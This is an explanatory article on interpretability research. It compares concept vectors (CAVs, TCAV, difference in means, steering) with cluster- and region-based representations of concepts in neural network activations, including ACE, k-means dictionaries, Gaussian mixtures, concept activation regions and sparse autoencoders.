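# Representing concepts as clusters in a neural network's activations, compared with concept vectors

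## Activations, concept vectors and clusters

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, called the layer's activations. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, look in these lists for concepts, which are properties that a person can name, such as "striped", "honest" or "a day of the week". Most of this work represents a concept as a direction, known as a concept vector. A smaller body of work represents it as a cluster or region where the activations of the concept's examples gather.

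Both approaches treat the m numbers that a layer produces for an input as one point in an m-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Layers in image networks often produce a grid of numbers with a width, a height and a number of channels, which the analyst flattens into one list. A language model produces one point per layer for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. These spaces commonly have thousands of dimensions, but distances, angles and averages work as they do in two dimensions, and the methods below use little else.

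*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which a network can "encode" a concept. In the first, someone can predict the concept from the activation with an error below a stated tolerance. In the second, the rest of the network uses this information, so changing the activation in the right way changes the output to match. The first doesn't imply the second, because a layer may carry information that no later computation uses.

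### Two ways to find a concept vector

The best-known method comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). To find a vector for "striped", an analyst runs photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier consists of a list of weights w and a number b, chosen so that w·h + b is positive when h is the activation of a striped example and negative otherwise. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The points where w·h + b equals zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary that is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. Some of the experiments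 used only 30 images per concept, and the concept need not be one the network's designers had in mind.

Difference in means is simpler. The analyst averages the activations of the examples with the concept, averages those of the examples without it, and subtracts:

d = (average of h with the concept) − (average of h without it)

This vector depends only on the two averages, while a trained classifier's vector also depends on how the examples scatter around them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the two vectors on language models from the Llama and Qwen families, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the similarity was 0.99 on Llama and 0.98 on Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 on Llama and 0.80 on Qwen, the model in which honest and dishonest examples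 overlapped most. Where the groups overlap, the classifier's boundary rotates to reduce mistakes, which turns its vector away from the line between the averages.

That rotation improves sorting, but a vector that separates two samples well may not point in the direction in which the concept varies. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tests CAVs from support vector machines, a common kind of linear classifier, on cases where the right answer is known. It warns that these CAVs can give arbitrary results when used to measure how sensitive a network is to a concept.

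### Reading, testing and steering

The simplest use of a concept vector is to score activations. The dot product v·h measures how far an activation h lies along the vector v, and an analyst can sort inputs by this score or by cosine similarity. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the vector reflected the pattern on suits and ties.

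A score of this kind concerns the activation only. To test whether the concept matters to the output, the same work introduced Testing with CAVs, or TCAV. Take a class such as "zebra" and a photograph x with activation h. Nudge h a very small distance along the CAV and see whether the network's raw output for "zebra" rises or falls. The rate of change is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇(zebra output at h) · v

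where ∇ denotes the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each entry of h. The TCAV score is the share of the class's examples for which S(x) is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

If the zebra output rises along the striped vector for 80 of 100 photographs, the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of each derivative, so a weak effect counts as much as a strong one.

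Any two sets of images, even random ones, yield a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random photographs, and keep the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5. This guards against meaningless vectors, but a stable vector can still capture more than the intended concept. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that CAVs can be inconsistent from one layer to the next, entangled with the vectors of other concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears.

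Steering goes further and changes the activation while the model runs. In its usual form the analyst adds a multiple of the concept vector,

h′ = h + αv

and looks at whether the output now expresses the concept. The number α sets the strength. Steering supplies evidence that reading cannot, and *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, turns to it for exactly this reason: linear classifiers often find features that play no causal part in the model.

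Adding a concept vector to a model's activations steers some behaviours more reliably than others. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied difference-in-means vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences between positive and negative activations pointed the same way, and when the two groups lay well apart along the vector. Braun's explanation is that a single direction approximates some behaviours badly. These results are correlations across datasets, so other explanations are possible, but they are a reason to consider representing concepts with something other than a single direction.

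### The linear representation hypothesis

The assumption behind most of these methods has a name, the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write down, each concept Ci has a vector ci, and an activation is the sum of the vectors of the concepts present:

h = c1 + c2 + … + cn

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes an activation as a weighted sum of concept vectors, so a concept can be present more or less strongly. The idea draws heavily on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier language models assigned to words, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". A plain sum doesn't preserve order, which Zhang and McCoy illustrate with digits. If the activation for the sequence 2, 1, 7 is the sum of a vector for each digit, then 2, 7, 1 has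 the same activation.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong claim, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. The strong claim has known counterexamples. Several language models place the days of the week on a circle, and one type of recurrent network encodes a token's position in concentric shells. The weak claim is nearly unfalsifiable, because its defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question.

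They propose dropping the general question. They argue that a claim of linear representation can be tested only once it specifies a model, a location in that model, a definition of the feature and a dataset. All four matter in practice. For example, one set of word embeddings scored 75% on an early test of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. To show why the definition of the feature matters, they cite a small network trained on records of games of Othello. Linear classifiers identified whether a square held a black or a white stone with only 62–75% accuracy. When Neel Nanda and colleagues instead tested whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. Only the definition of the feature had changed, but anyone relying on the earlier result would have concluded that the representation was non-linear.

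Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, extend the hypothesis to concepts that nobody has listed in advance. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Its encoder gives every entry a strength, usually zero, and its decoder multiplies each entry's vector by its strength and adds up the results. The dictionary usually has more entries than the activation space has dimensions, because this line of work assumes that models represent more features than they have dimensions, according to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). Training uses no concept labels, so somebody has to work out afterwards which entry, if any, stands for a given concept. One entry found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its strength made the model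 write about the bridge. An SAE is still a collection of directions, although it is closely related to k-means, the standard clustering method.

### Clusters, centroids and mixtures

A cluster is a group of activations that lie closer to one another than to the rest. Its centroid is their average, which is also the point with the smallest average squared distance to them (Calafiore and Fracastoro, 2019, *Sparse ℓ1 and ℓ2 Center Classifiers*).

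With labelled examples of a concept, finding its centroid only requires averaging their activations. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, do this for image classes, using a handful of labelled examples per class, and assign each new image to the class with the nearest centroid. Without labels, the usual tool is k-means. The analyst chooses a number k and k starting centroids. The algorithm assigns every activation to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The total squared distance between activations and their centroids never increases from one round to the next, but the final clusters may not be the best possible and can depend on the starting centroids. K-means doesn't name the clusters, so a person or another program has to inspect each cluster's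 members and decide whether they share a concept.

K-means gives every activation wholly to one cluster and measures distance equally in all directions. A Gaussian mixture relaxes both. It describes the activations as a blend of K bell-shaped clouds, each with a centre μk, a covariance Ck that records how far the cloud stretches in each direction, and a weight πk for its share of the data:

p(h) = Σk πk N(h; μk, Ck)

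N stands for the Gaussian density. For any activation the model then gives the probability that cloud k produced it, a quantity that statisticians call the responsibility of k:

Rk(h) = πk N(h; μk, Ck) / Σj πj N(h; μj, Cj)

A point between two clouds can thus belong 60% to one and 40% to the other. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fit mixtures of up to 32,000 clouds to language models' activations. They use k-means to place the initial centres, and training then adjusts the centres and shapes together.

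### From a line to a curved surface

The table lists the objects covered so far, and some that later methods use, in rough order of generality. In the table, q is a number or a short list of numbers that specifies one point of the set.

| Shape | Points it contains | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | qd, for a single vector d | The starting case |
| Linear subspace | Lq, where L holds several directions | Variation in more than one way |
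| Affine subspace | Lq + b | An offset b, so the set need not pass through the origin |
| Cluster | Points near a centroid, or a Gaussian cloud around it | Limited extent |
| Union of clusters | Points in any of several clusters | Separate places for one concept |
| Manifold | Points on a curve or curved surface | Bending, with a continuous path from point to point |

The first three rows nest exactly. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares such shapes on language models, treats a linear subspace as an affine subspace with b = 0, and a direction as a one-dimensional linear subspace. The rows below do not nest as strictly. An affine subspace extends without limit, unlike a cluster, so neither is a special case of the other. But a Gaussian cloud that is long in a few directions and thin in the rest looks much like a bounded patch of an affine subspace,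 and enough flat patches side by side can approximate a curve.

The shapes further down the table are more flexible, but fitting them takes more data or more assumptions about the concept. For example, the curve-fitting method that Appapogu and colleagues test needs ordered concept values, so it works for days and years but has no obvious way to handle animals.

### Two centroids make a hyperplane

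Directions and clusters look like rival pictures, but in the simplest case they give the same classifier. Suppose a concept's examples have centroid m1, everything else has centroid m2, and a new activation h counts as an instance of the concept when it lies nearer to m1. Writing |a| for the length of a vector a, the condition is

|h − m1|² < |h − m2|²

Multiply out both sides. The term |h|² appears on each and cancels, and what remains is

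2(m1 − m2)·h > |m1|² − |m2|²

Nearest-centroid classification with two clusters is a linear test. Calafiore and Fracastoro observe that its weight vector is the difference between the two centroids, or the difference in means. The boundary is the hyperplane that bisects the line segment between the centroids at a right angle. An analyst who computes a difference-in-means vector and sets the threshold halfway between the means is therefore doing nearest-centroid classification. This equivalence holds when both methods use the same centroids, and k-means run on unlabelled data may well find different ones.

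The boundary between two clusters also depends on how one measures distance. If both clusters have the same stretched shape and the analyst corrects for it, the boundary stays flat but tilts. If the clusters are Gaussian with different shapes, the squared terms no longer cancel, so the boundary generally curves.

With more than two centroids, each still has a linear score. Snell and colleagues derive it for their classifier, where the centroid mk nearest to h is the one with the largest value of 2mk·h − |mk|². The boundary between any two centroids is flat, and the points on one centroid's side of all its boundaries form its Voronoi cell. Each k-means cluster therefore occupies a convex cell, meaning that a line segment between two points in the cell never leaves it. A concept can also be represented by several cells, whose union can be non-convex or in separate pieces. This suits concepts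 that no single hyperplane separates from the rest. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) designed the method in *Concept Activation Regions* for such concepts.

A two-dimensional example shows how clusters and concept vectors differ. Let the concept's centroid be m1 = (4, 0) and the other centroid m2 = (0, 0), and write an activation as h = (x, y). The activation is closer to m1 when 8x > 16, so the boundary is the line x = 2. The concept vector points along the x-axis, and scaled to length 1 it gives each activation the score x. The point (10, 0) scores 10 and the concept's centroid scores 4, so ranking by the vector would put the point far above the average example of the concept. But the point is 6 units from that centroid, in a region where the concept may have no examples.

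With two clusters, this doesn't affect the classification, since (10, 0) is on the concept's side of the boundary either way. If we add a third cluster, for another concept, with its centroid at (12, 0), the original concept's cell becomes the strip between x = 2 and x = 8, and (10, 0) falls in the new cluster's cell. Sorting by the original vector would still put (10, 0) at the top.

Steering shows the same split. Adding the vector (4, 0) to an activation at (0, 5) gives (4, 5), and adding it again gives (8, 5), past the concept and on towards whatever lies beyond. Shafran and colleagues instead move the activation part of the way to a centroid μ,

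h′ = (1 − α)h + αμ

with α between 0 and 1, on the grounds that a centroid is an absolute location. This cannot overshoot. At full strength it lands on (4, 0) exactly, but it also wipes out the 5 in the second coordinate, which may have carried something else that the model needed.

A concept may have a location in activation space as well as a direction. If only the direction matters, the point at (10, 0) is a strong instance of the concept, and the centroid merely reflects which examples the analyst happened to collect. If the location matters too, a concept vector leaves out part of the representation. A single location may not be enough either. Shafran and colleagues found that a broad concept such as emotions typically covers several neighbouring Gaussian clouds, each with a narrower theme. The average of several locations can fall where there are no examples.

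## Automatic concept discovery in images by k-means (ACE)

To compute a concept activation vector, somebody has to choose a concept and collect examples of it, so the method can miss concepts that a network relies on but nobody thought to test. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) addressed this with Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), the first widely used method to find concepts as clusters. ACE needs only a trained image classifier and some images of one class. It returns groups of image pieces, such as tyres and police logos for the class "police van", ranked by importance to the class.

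### From images to ranked clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on Inception-V3, a standard image classifier at the time. They used 100 classes picked at random from the 1,000 in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ACE processes each class in six steps.

1. Take 50 images of the class and cut each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. The different sizes are meant to capture whole objects, their parts and their textures.
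2. Resize every piece to the input size that the network expects, fill any gaps with grey, and record the activation at one late layer.
3. Run k-means on these activations with k = 25.
4. In each cluster, keep the 40 pieces nearest the centroid and discard the rest as outliers.
5. Discard weak clusters. A cluster survives if its pieces come from more than half of the images, or if they come from more than a quarter of the images and outnumber them, or if there are more than twice as many pieces as images.
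6. Train a CAV for each surviving cluster, with its pieces as the positive examples, and rank the clusters by TCAV score, the share of the class's images whose output for the class rises along the CAV.

The fifth step removes clusters unrelated to the class. If one photograph of a police van shows a lot of grass, the pieces of grass resemble each other and form a cluster, even if no other photograph contains grass. The size limits in this step presumably apply to clusters before trimming, since trimmed clusters have at most 40 pieces. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two clustering algorithms that determine the number of clusters automatically, but k-means gave the best results.

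ACE therefore finds a concept as a cluster and measures its importance as a vector. The cluster affects the score only through the direction of its CAV, so the score depends on how the output changes when a whole image's activation moves in that direction, even if the activation lies far from the cluster. This matters when clusters look alike, as when ACE found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as separate concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents them differently or whether they should form one "ocean" concept. We can't tell from the TCAV scores, because clusters in different places can have similar effects on the output.

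### Tests with people and with altered images

Thirty people took part in two studies. In one, they picked out the image that didn't belong from a set of six. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. In the other, they compared four pieces from an ACE cluster with four random pieces from the same class, and chose the cluster as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. When they described their choice in one word, an average of 56% used the most common word or a synonym.

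These results show that the clusters ACE returns are coherent, but they cover a small part of the image pieces it starts with. Cutting 50 images as described gives about 7,250 pieces, and 25 clusters of 40 pieces contain at most 1,000 of them. Participants saw pieces from near the cluster centres, where agreement should be easiest.

To test the concepts' importance, Ghorbani and colleagues cut up 1,000 new images from the same classes and matched each piece to the most similar concept. Showing the network only the pieces matched to the five highest-ranked concepts restored about 80% of its original accuracy. Removing those pieces made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

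The researchers also placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network assigned more than 80% of these images to the right class for 20 of the classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. For many classes, then, the network needs the right pieces but not their usual arrangement. For basketball, players' jerseys unexpectedly ranked above the ball in importance, and 48 of 50 training images the researchers inspected contained a jersey.

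All these experiments alter images, so they test the clusters and the ranking together. They don't show that a CAV summarizes its cluster well. Some clusters were incoherent, although none of these ranked among the top five concepts of any class.

### K-means as a dictionary with one atom per activation

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that ACE and several later methods solve versions of the same problem, known as dictionary learning. A dictionary is a set of k vectors v1, …, vk, called atoms. The aim is to approximate every activation h by a weighted sum of atoms,

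h ≈ u1v1 + u2v2 + … + ukvk

with the smallest possible total squared error. The methods differ in the weights and atoms that they allow:

- **K-means** sets one weight to 1 and all others to 0, so it replaces each activation with the nearest centroid.
- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** allows any weights but requires the atoms to be perpendicular to one another.
- **Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF)** allows several atoms at once but no negative numbers, either in the weights or in the atoms.
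- **Sparse autoencoders** compute the weights with a small network and allow only a few of them to differ from zero.

K-means represents each activation with one atom and also fixes that atom's weight at 1. In the earlier example, the centroid is (4, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). A method that used one atom with a free weight could reconstruct the activation exactly, as 2.5 × (4, 0), but k-means returns (4, 0). It therefore records which concept an activation has, but not how strongly. If an image piece shows two concepts at once, k-means has to pick one or give the combination its own centroid.

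This account treats the centroid as the concept vector. ACE instead ranks concepts using a trained CAV, which also depends on the negative examples and generally points in a different direction from the centroid.

Fel and colleagues compared k-means, PCA and NMF on the last layer before the output of three image classifiers and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes. Each table cell lists the results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order.

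| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Sparsity: share of weights equal to zero (higher is better) | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Instability: change in the atoms between subsets of the data (lower is better) | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
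| Distance between the distributions of real and reconstructed activations (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
| Distance from a reconstruction to the nearest real activations (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

PCA reconstructed activations best on all three networks, as expected, because no other set of k atoms can achieve a lower squared error. K-means was the sparsest and most stable method. Its reconstructions also lay closest to real activations on EfficientNetV2 and tied with NMF's on the other two networks. The distributions matched best with NMF on EfficientNetV2 and with PCA on ResNet50, and the two methods tied on MobileNetV2.

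The stability of k-means is better evidence for clusters than its sparsity or the closeness of its reconstructions to real activations. K-means found nearly the same centroids in different subsets of the images, which its definition doesn't guarantee. Its sparsity does follow from its definition, since one non-zero weight out of 20 gives 0.95 for any data. Its reconstructions lie near real activations largely because each one is an average of real activations.

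Fel and colleagues preferred NMF as a compromise. It had the best score outright in only one cell of the table, but it reconstructed activations nearly as well as PCA while using far fewer atoms for each. They also pointed out that PCA, despite its low error, may miss a concept that every example shares, such as a dog's head in pictures of dogs, because it looks for directions in which activations vary.

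In an earlier comparison, *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could understand the concepts. They replaced ACE's image pieces with the activations at each position of a network's last feature map, so they could also feed the reconstructed activations back into the network and check whether its prediction changed. With 5 to 50 concepts per class, PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means did worst.

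They then showed 157 people an image with one concept highlighted and asked which of five sets of examples it matched. Each person saw concepts from only one method.

| Network and dataset | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

PCA preserved the predictions best, but its concepts were the hardest for people to recognize. K-means concepts were clearly easier to recognize than PCA's on both ResNet50 tasks, but the difference on Inception-V3 could be due to chance. NMF's advantage over k-means was statistically significant only on Inception-V3. On this evidence, the main weakness of k-means was that it lost information, since its concepts were often about as recognizable as NMF's.

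### Splitting the concepts of a single neuron

Clustering can also start from a neuron (one entry in a layer's list of activations). Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) separates these responses with a method similar to ACE, but applied to whole images.

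They took the 100 images that most strongly activated a neuron in Inception-V3 and recorded the activations of all 2,048 neurons in the layer. They merged similar images into groups, step by step, until the remaining groups were further apart than a chosen threshold. The number of groups then set the number of clusters for k-means, whereas ACE fixes that number in advance. After running k-means, they removed outliers and clusters with fewer than five images. They then averaged the activations in each remaining cluster and scaled the average to length 1 to get one concept vector per cluster.

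Neuron 35 responded to apples, sports scenes and three images of net-like patterns. The method dropped the net images because there were too few of them, and returned one vector for apples and one for sports. Neuron 1 responded to underwater scenes, which split into general scenes and scuba divers at one threshold but formed a single cluster at a higher one. The number of concepts in a neuron therefore depends partly on the threshold the analyst chooses.

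To check the vectors, O'Mahony and colleagues collected the images whose activations projected furthest along them and asked eight people, three of them experts in the field, to judge the results. In four questions, participants had to find an image that belonged to a different concept from the same neuron, and everyone answered all four correctly. In the remaining questions, they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. With only eight participants and eight neurons, the study shows that the method can work but is too small to show how often.

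The activations in each cluster were also much more similar to their concept vector than to the neuron's own direction. This is weak evidence, because an average usually resembles the points it was computed from. As in ACE, the method used each cluster to find a concept and then replaced the cluster with a vector. Scaling the average to length 1 discards its distance from the origin, so the final vector no longer specifies a location.

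### What replaced k-means in vision

These studies are now mostly of historical interest. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) suggested sparse autoencoders as a technique that vision researchers might still borrow from work on language models. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) lists sparse autoencoders among the most widely used methods for extracting concepts.

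*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for the change. SAEs train in small batches, so they can process hundreds of millions of activations, and they reconstruct activations well. On DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, a common type of SAE accounted for about 90% of the variance in the activations, compared with 67% for a version of NMF. However, the SAE was less stable across training runs. When the researchers repeated the training from a different random start and matched up the two dictionaries, the average cosine similarity was 0.54 for the SAE and 0.93 for NMF.

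To fix this, they use k-means to reduce the activations to 32,000 centroids, then require every SAE atom to be a weighted average of these centroids, give or take a small correction. Stability rose to 0.93 with almost no loss in reconstruction. They also tested how well the methods separate objects that appear together, using collages of known objects and checking whether each object had a concept that indicated its presence. On DINOv2, k-means scored 77%, the common SAE 81% and the SAE built on centroids about 95%.

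One open problem with SAEs in vision is instability. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) traces part of it to the encoder, which computes all the weights in a single pass. The paper replaces the encoder with a separate optimization for each activation, and reports dictionaries 17.6% more consistent than the average of six SAE variants across vision and language models. Dictionary size also matters, much as k does in k-means. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE entries with attributes that people had annotated, then changed one attribute at a time in the images. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably to the changes, so the paper recommends moderate sizes.

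*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) also returns to assigning each activation to a single concept. It divides an image into small patches and gives each patch exactly one of 1,024 learned prototypes, with at most 16 prototypes per image. For each prototype in use, it also stores an attribute, a code for how the prototype's region of the image differs from the prototype itself. For example, a prototype might stand for wheels and its attribute for the type of wheel. A decoder then reconstructs DINOv2's overall representation of the image from the prototypes, their positions and their attributes.

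This largely avoids the information loss that limited k-means. A linear classifier trained on the reconstruction reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2 itself. Using only the prototype assignments, without the attributes, lowered accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. On a dataset with labelled object parts, DisParQ scored 16.3 for how consistently a concept covered the same part across images, while the best of three SAEs trained on the same DINOv2 activations scored 9.8.

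In a study with 120 people, participants matched DisParQ's concepts to the correct region of a new image 69% of the time, compared with 53% for *CFM* (2026), which applies an SAE to the patches of another vision model. Guessing would give 25%. DisParQ also sharpens the grid of activations before assigning prototypes and trains the prototypes together with its decoder, so its lead over the SAEs may come as much from these additions as from assigning one concept to each patch.

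## Concept activation regions: a curved boundary instead of a hyperplane

ACE and similar methods find a concept as a cluster and then reduce it to a vector. Crabbé and van der Schaar worked with concepts that people had already labelled, and represented each one as a region. They used the same positive and negative examples as a CAV, but replaced its hyperplane with a boundary that can curve. The part of activation space on the concept's side of the boundary is its concept activation region, or CAR, which may consist of several separate pieces. Their paper is the most direct comparison available between regions and CAVs, because both methods start from the same examples, networks and layers.

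### Separable classes, inseparable concept

An image classifier with four classes, tiger, zebra, lion and cow, typically computes a score for each class in its final step as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, plus a constant. The points where two classes have equal scores form a hyperplane. In a network that classifies well, hyperplanes must therefore separate the classes' activations in that layer.

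Training does not require the same of "striped". Suppose the tiger and zebra clusters sit at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two corners. A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, but not the striped animals from the plain ones. A CAV would therefore do badly, even though the activations for striped and plain animals are in different places.

This arrangement is possible, but the example doesn't show how common it is. In three or more dimensions, four clusters need not lie in one plane. If they are at the corners of a tetrahedron, a plane can separate any two of them from the other two. The problem is most likely in layers with few dimensions compared to the number of clusters.

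### From smoothness to a density

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace linear separability with an assumption they call concept smoothness. A layer encodes a concept if we can divide its activation space into two parts, one with mostly positive examples and one with mostly negative examples, so that two activations close together in a densely populated area always fall in the same part. The boundary between the parts can be a hyperplane or any other shape.

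To measure closeness they use a kernel κ(h, h′), a function that grows as h and h′ get closer. The concept density at an activation h is then

ρ(h) = (average of κ(h, p) over the positive examples p) − (average of κ(h, n) over the negative examples n)

This density can be negative, unlike an ordinary density. It is close to zero where positive and negative examples balance, and also where no examples are nearby.

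Four points are enough to see how it works. Let the positive examples be (1, 1) and (−1, −1), let the negative examples be (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and use the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two points. From (1, 1), the squared distance is 0 to itself, 8 to the other positive example and 4 to each negative one. So

- positive average = (e⁰ + e⁻⁴)/2 ≈ 0.51
- negative average = (e⁻² + e⁻²)/2 ≈ 0.14
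- ρ(1, 1) ≈ 0.51 − 0.14 = 0.37

The density at (−1, −1) is also 0.37, and at the two negative examples it is −0.37. It is zero along both axes, so the points with positive density fill the top-right and bottom-left quadrants. No line separates the positive examples from the negative ones, because the segments joining each pair cross at the origin. Difference in means fails because both averages are (0, 0), which makes the concept vector zero.

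The density can also peak and then fade along a straight line, which a concept vector's score can't. On the diagonal outwards from (1, 1), the density peaks at about (1.2, 1.2) and is below 10⁻³⁵ at (10, 10).

### The classifier that draws the region

The points with positive density would already make a usable region, but checking an activation means comparing it with every example. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead train a support vector classifier, which keeps only the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. It gives each of these a weight, and adds a constant β:

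s(h) = Σ aᵢ κ(h, pᵢ) − Σ bⱼ κ(h, nⱼ) + β

The region consists of all activations for which s(h) is positive. With a Gaussian kernel, both sums approach zero far from the examples, so the sign of β determines whether an activation there is in the region. Activations unlike any of the examples are therefore either all inside the region or all outside it, and being inside means little for them. The density does at least show when there are no examples nearby.

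If the kernel depends only on distance, as the Gaussian kernel does, then rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole activation space does not change which inputs fall in the region. These changes, called isometries, preserve all distances and therefore all kernel values. Training uses the activations only through those values, so it gives the classifier the same weights as before. This invariance matters because one could rotate a layer's activations and undo the rotation in the next layer without changing the network's outputs.

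In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023), Crabbé and van der Schaar examined networks whose output stays the same when the input changes in certain ways, for example when an image shifts sideways. CAR and CAV explanations stayed the same only in layers whose activations also did. Averaging the explanations over shifted copies of the input fixed this, and did so faster for CARs than for CAVs.

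### TCAR, feature importance and local concept vectors

With a region there is no single vector along which to measure a derivative, so TCAV needs a replacement. The TCAR score is a simple count:

TCAR = (number of class examples inside the concept's region) / (number of class examples)

A similar score compares two concepts by dividing the number of examples in both concepts' regions by the number in at least one of them. For handwritten digits, this score was high for concepts that tend to appear together, such as loops and curved lines.

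The density can also be used to find which parts of an input make a concept present. Integrated Gradients, a standard attribution method, compares an input with a baseline such as a black image and divides the change in a function's value among the pixels. Crabbé and van der Schaar applied it to the concept density instead of the class output. They couldn't use the support vector classifier because its yes-or-no answer has no useful gradient. They first tried a density built from the support vectors alone, but the importance scores often vanished because the Gaussian kernel decays so quickly, so they used all the examples instead.

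The scores correlated only weakly with ordinary feature importance for the class (absolute correlation below 0.25 on all datasets), so they contain information specific to the concept. Scores for concepts that depend on similar pixels also correlated with each other, at 0.71 for loops and curved lines. In photographs of birds, however, some maps for breast colour highlighted pixels outside the breast. The classifier may be detecting other features that tend to occur with the colour.

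An appendix shows how to recover concept vectors from the density. The gradient of ρ at h points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, so it serves as a local concept vector. In the four-point example, the gradients at the two positive examples point away from the origin in opposite directions, so a single global vector could not match both.

With the linear kernel κ(h, h′) = h·h′, the density simplifies to

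ρ(h) = h · (average positive example − average negative example)

and its gradient is the difference in means everywhere. The familiar concept vector is thus a special case of the density. Multiplying the local vector by the gradient of a class output gives a curved version of the sensitivity in TCAV. Crabbé and van der Schaar define this score, but their experiments use TCAR.

### How much accuracy the curve adds

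They compared CARs with CAVs on three datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the four concepts are loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature. The ECG dataset contains single heartbeats, which a network classifies as normal or abnormal, and the concepts are four categories of abnormal beat. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, and the concepts are 112 visual attributes such as wing colour. For each concept, they took 200 positive and 200 negative examples from the training set, fitted both classifiers at several layers, and tested them on 100 new examples. On MNIST and ECG, they repeated this ten times with different examples.

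CARs were substantially more accurate than CAVs, especially in the later layers. Their accuracy also tended to rise with depth, averaging 93% across concepts in the last hidden layer of Inception-V3, the network used for the bird images. Tuning the kernel there didn't improve on the default settings. In two of that network's earlier layers, some of the classifiers were not significantly better than chance.

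Crabbé and van der Schaar explain the growing gap with Cover's theorem, by which a hyperplane can almost always separate a set of points, however they are labelled, if the space has at least as many dimensions as there are points. Early layers tend to have many dimensions and later ones fewer, so CAVs should separate examples less well in later layers.

This fits MNIST well. The network's last hidden layer has only five units, and the concepts are groups of digits. Every 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9 counts as having a loop, even a 2 written without one. A loop classifier therefore has to separate these five digits from the other five in five dimensions, which is a slightly larger version of the stripes problem.

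The theorem explains less about the bird results. Inception-V3's last hidden layer has 2,048 dimensions, so a hyperplane should be able to separate 400 training examples, and the CAVs' errors must come from poor generalization to new ones. The two classifiers also used different training algorithms, so the boundary's shape may not explain the whole gap. The gap was much smaller when Crabbé and van der Schaar repeated the experiment on ResNet-50, where CARs scored 89% and CAVs 87%, each give or take one point.

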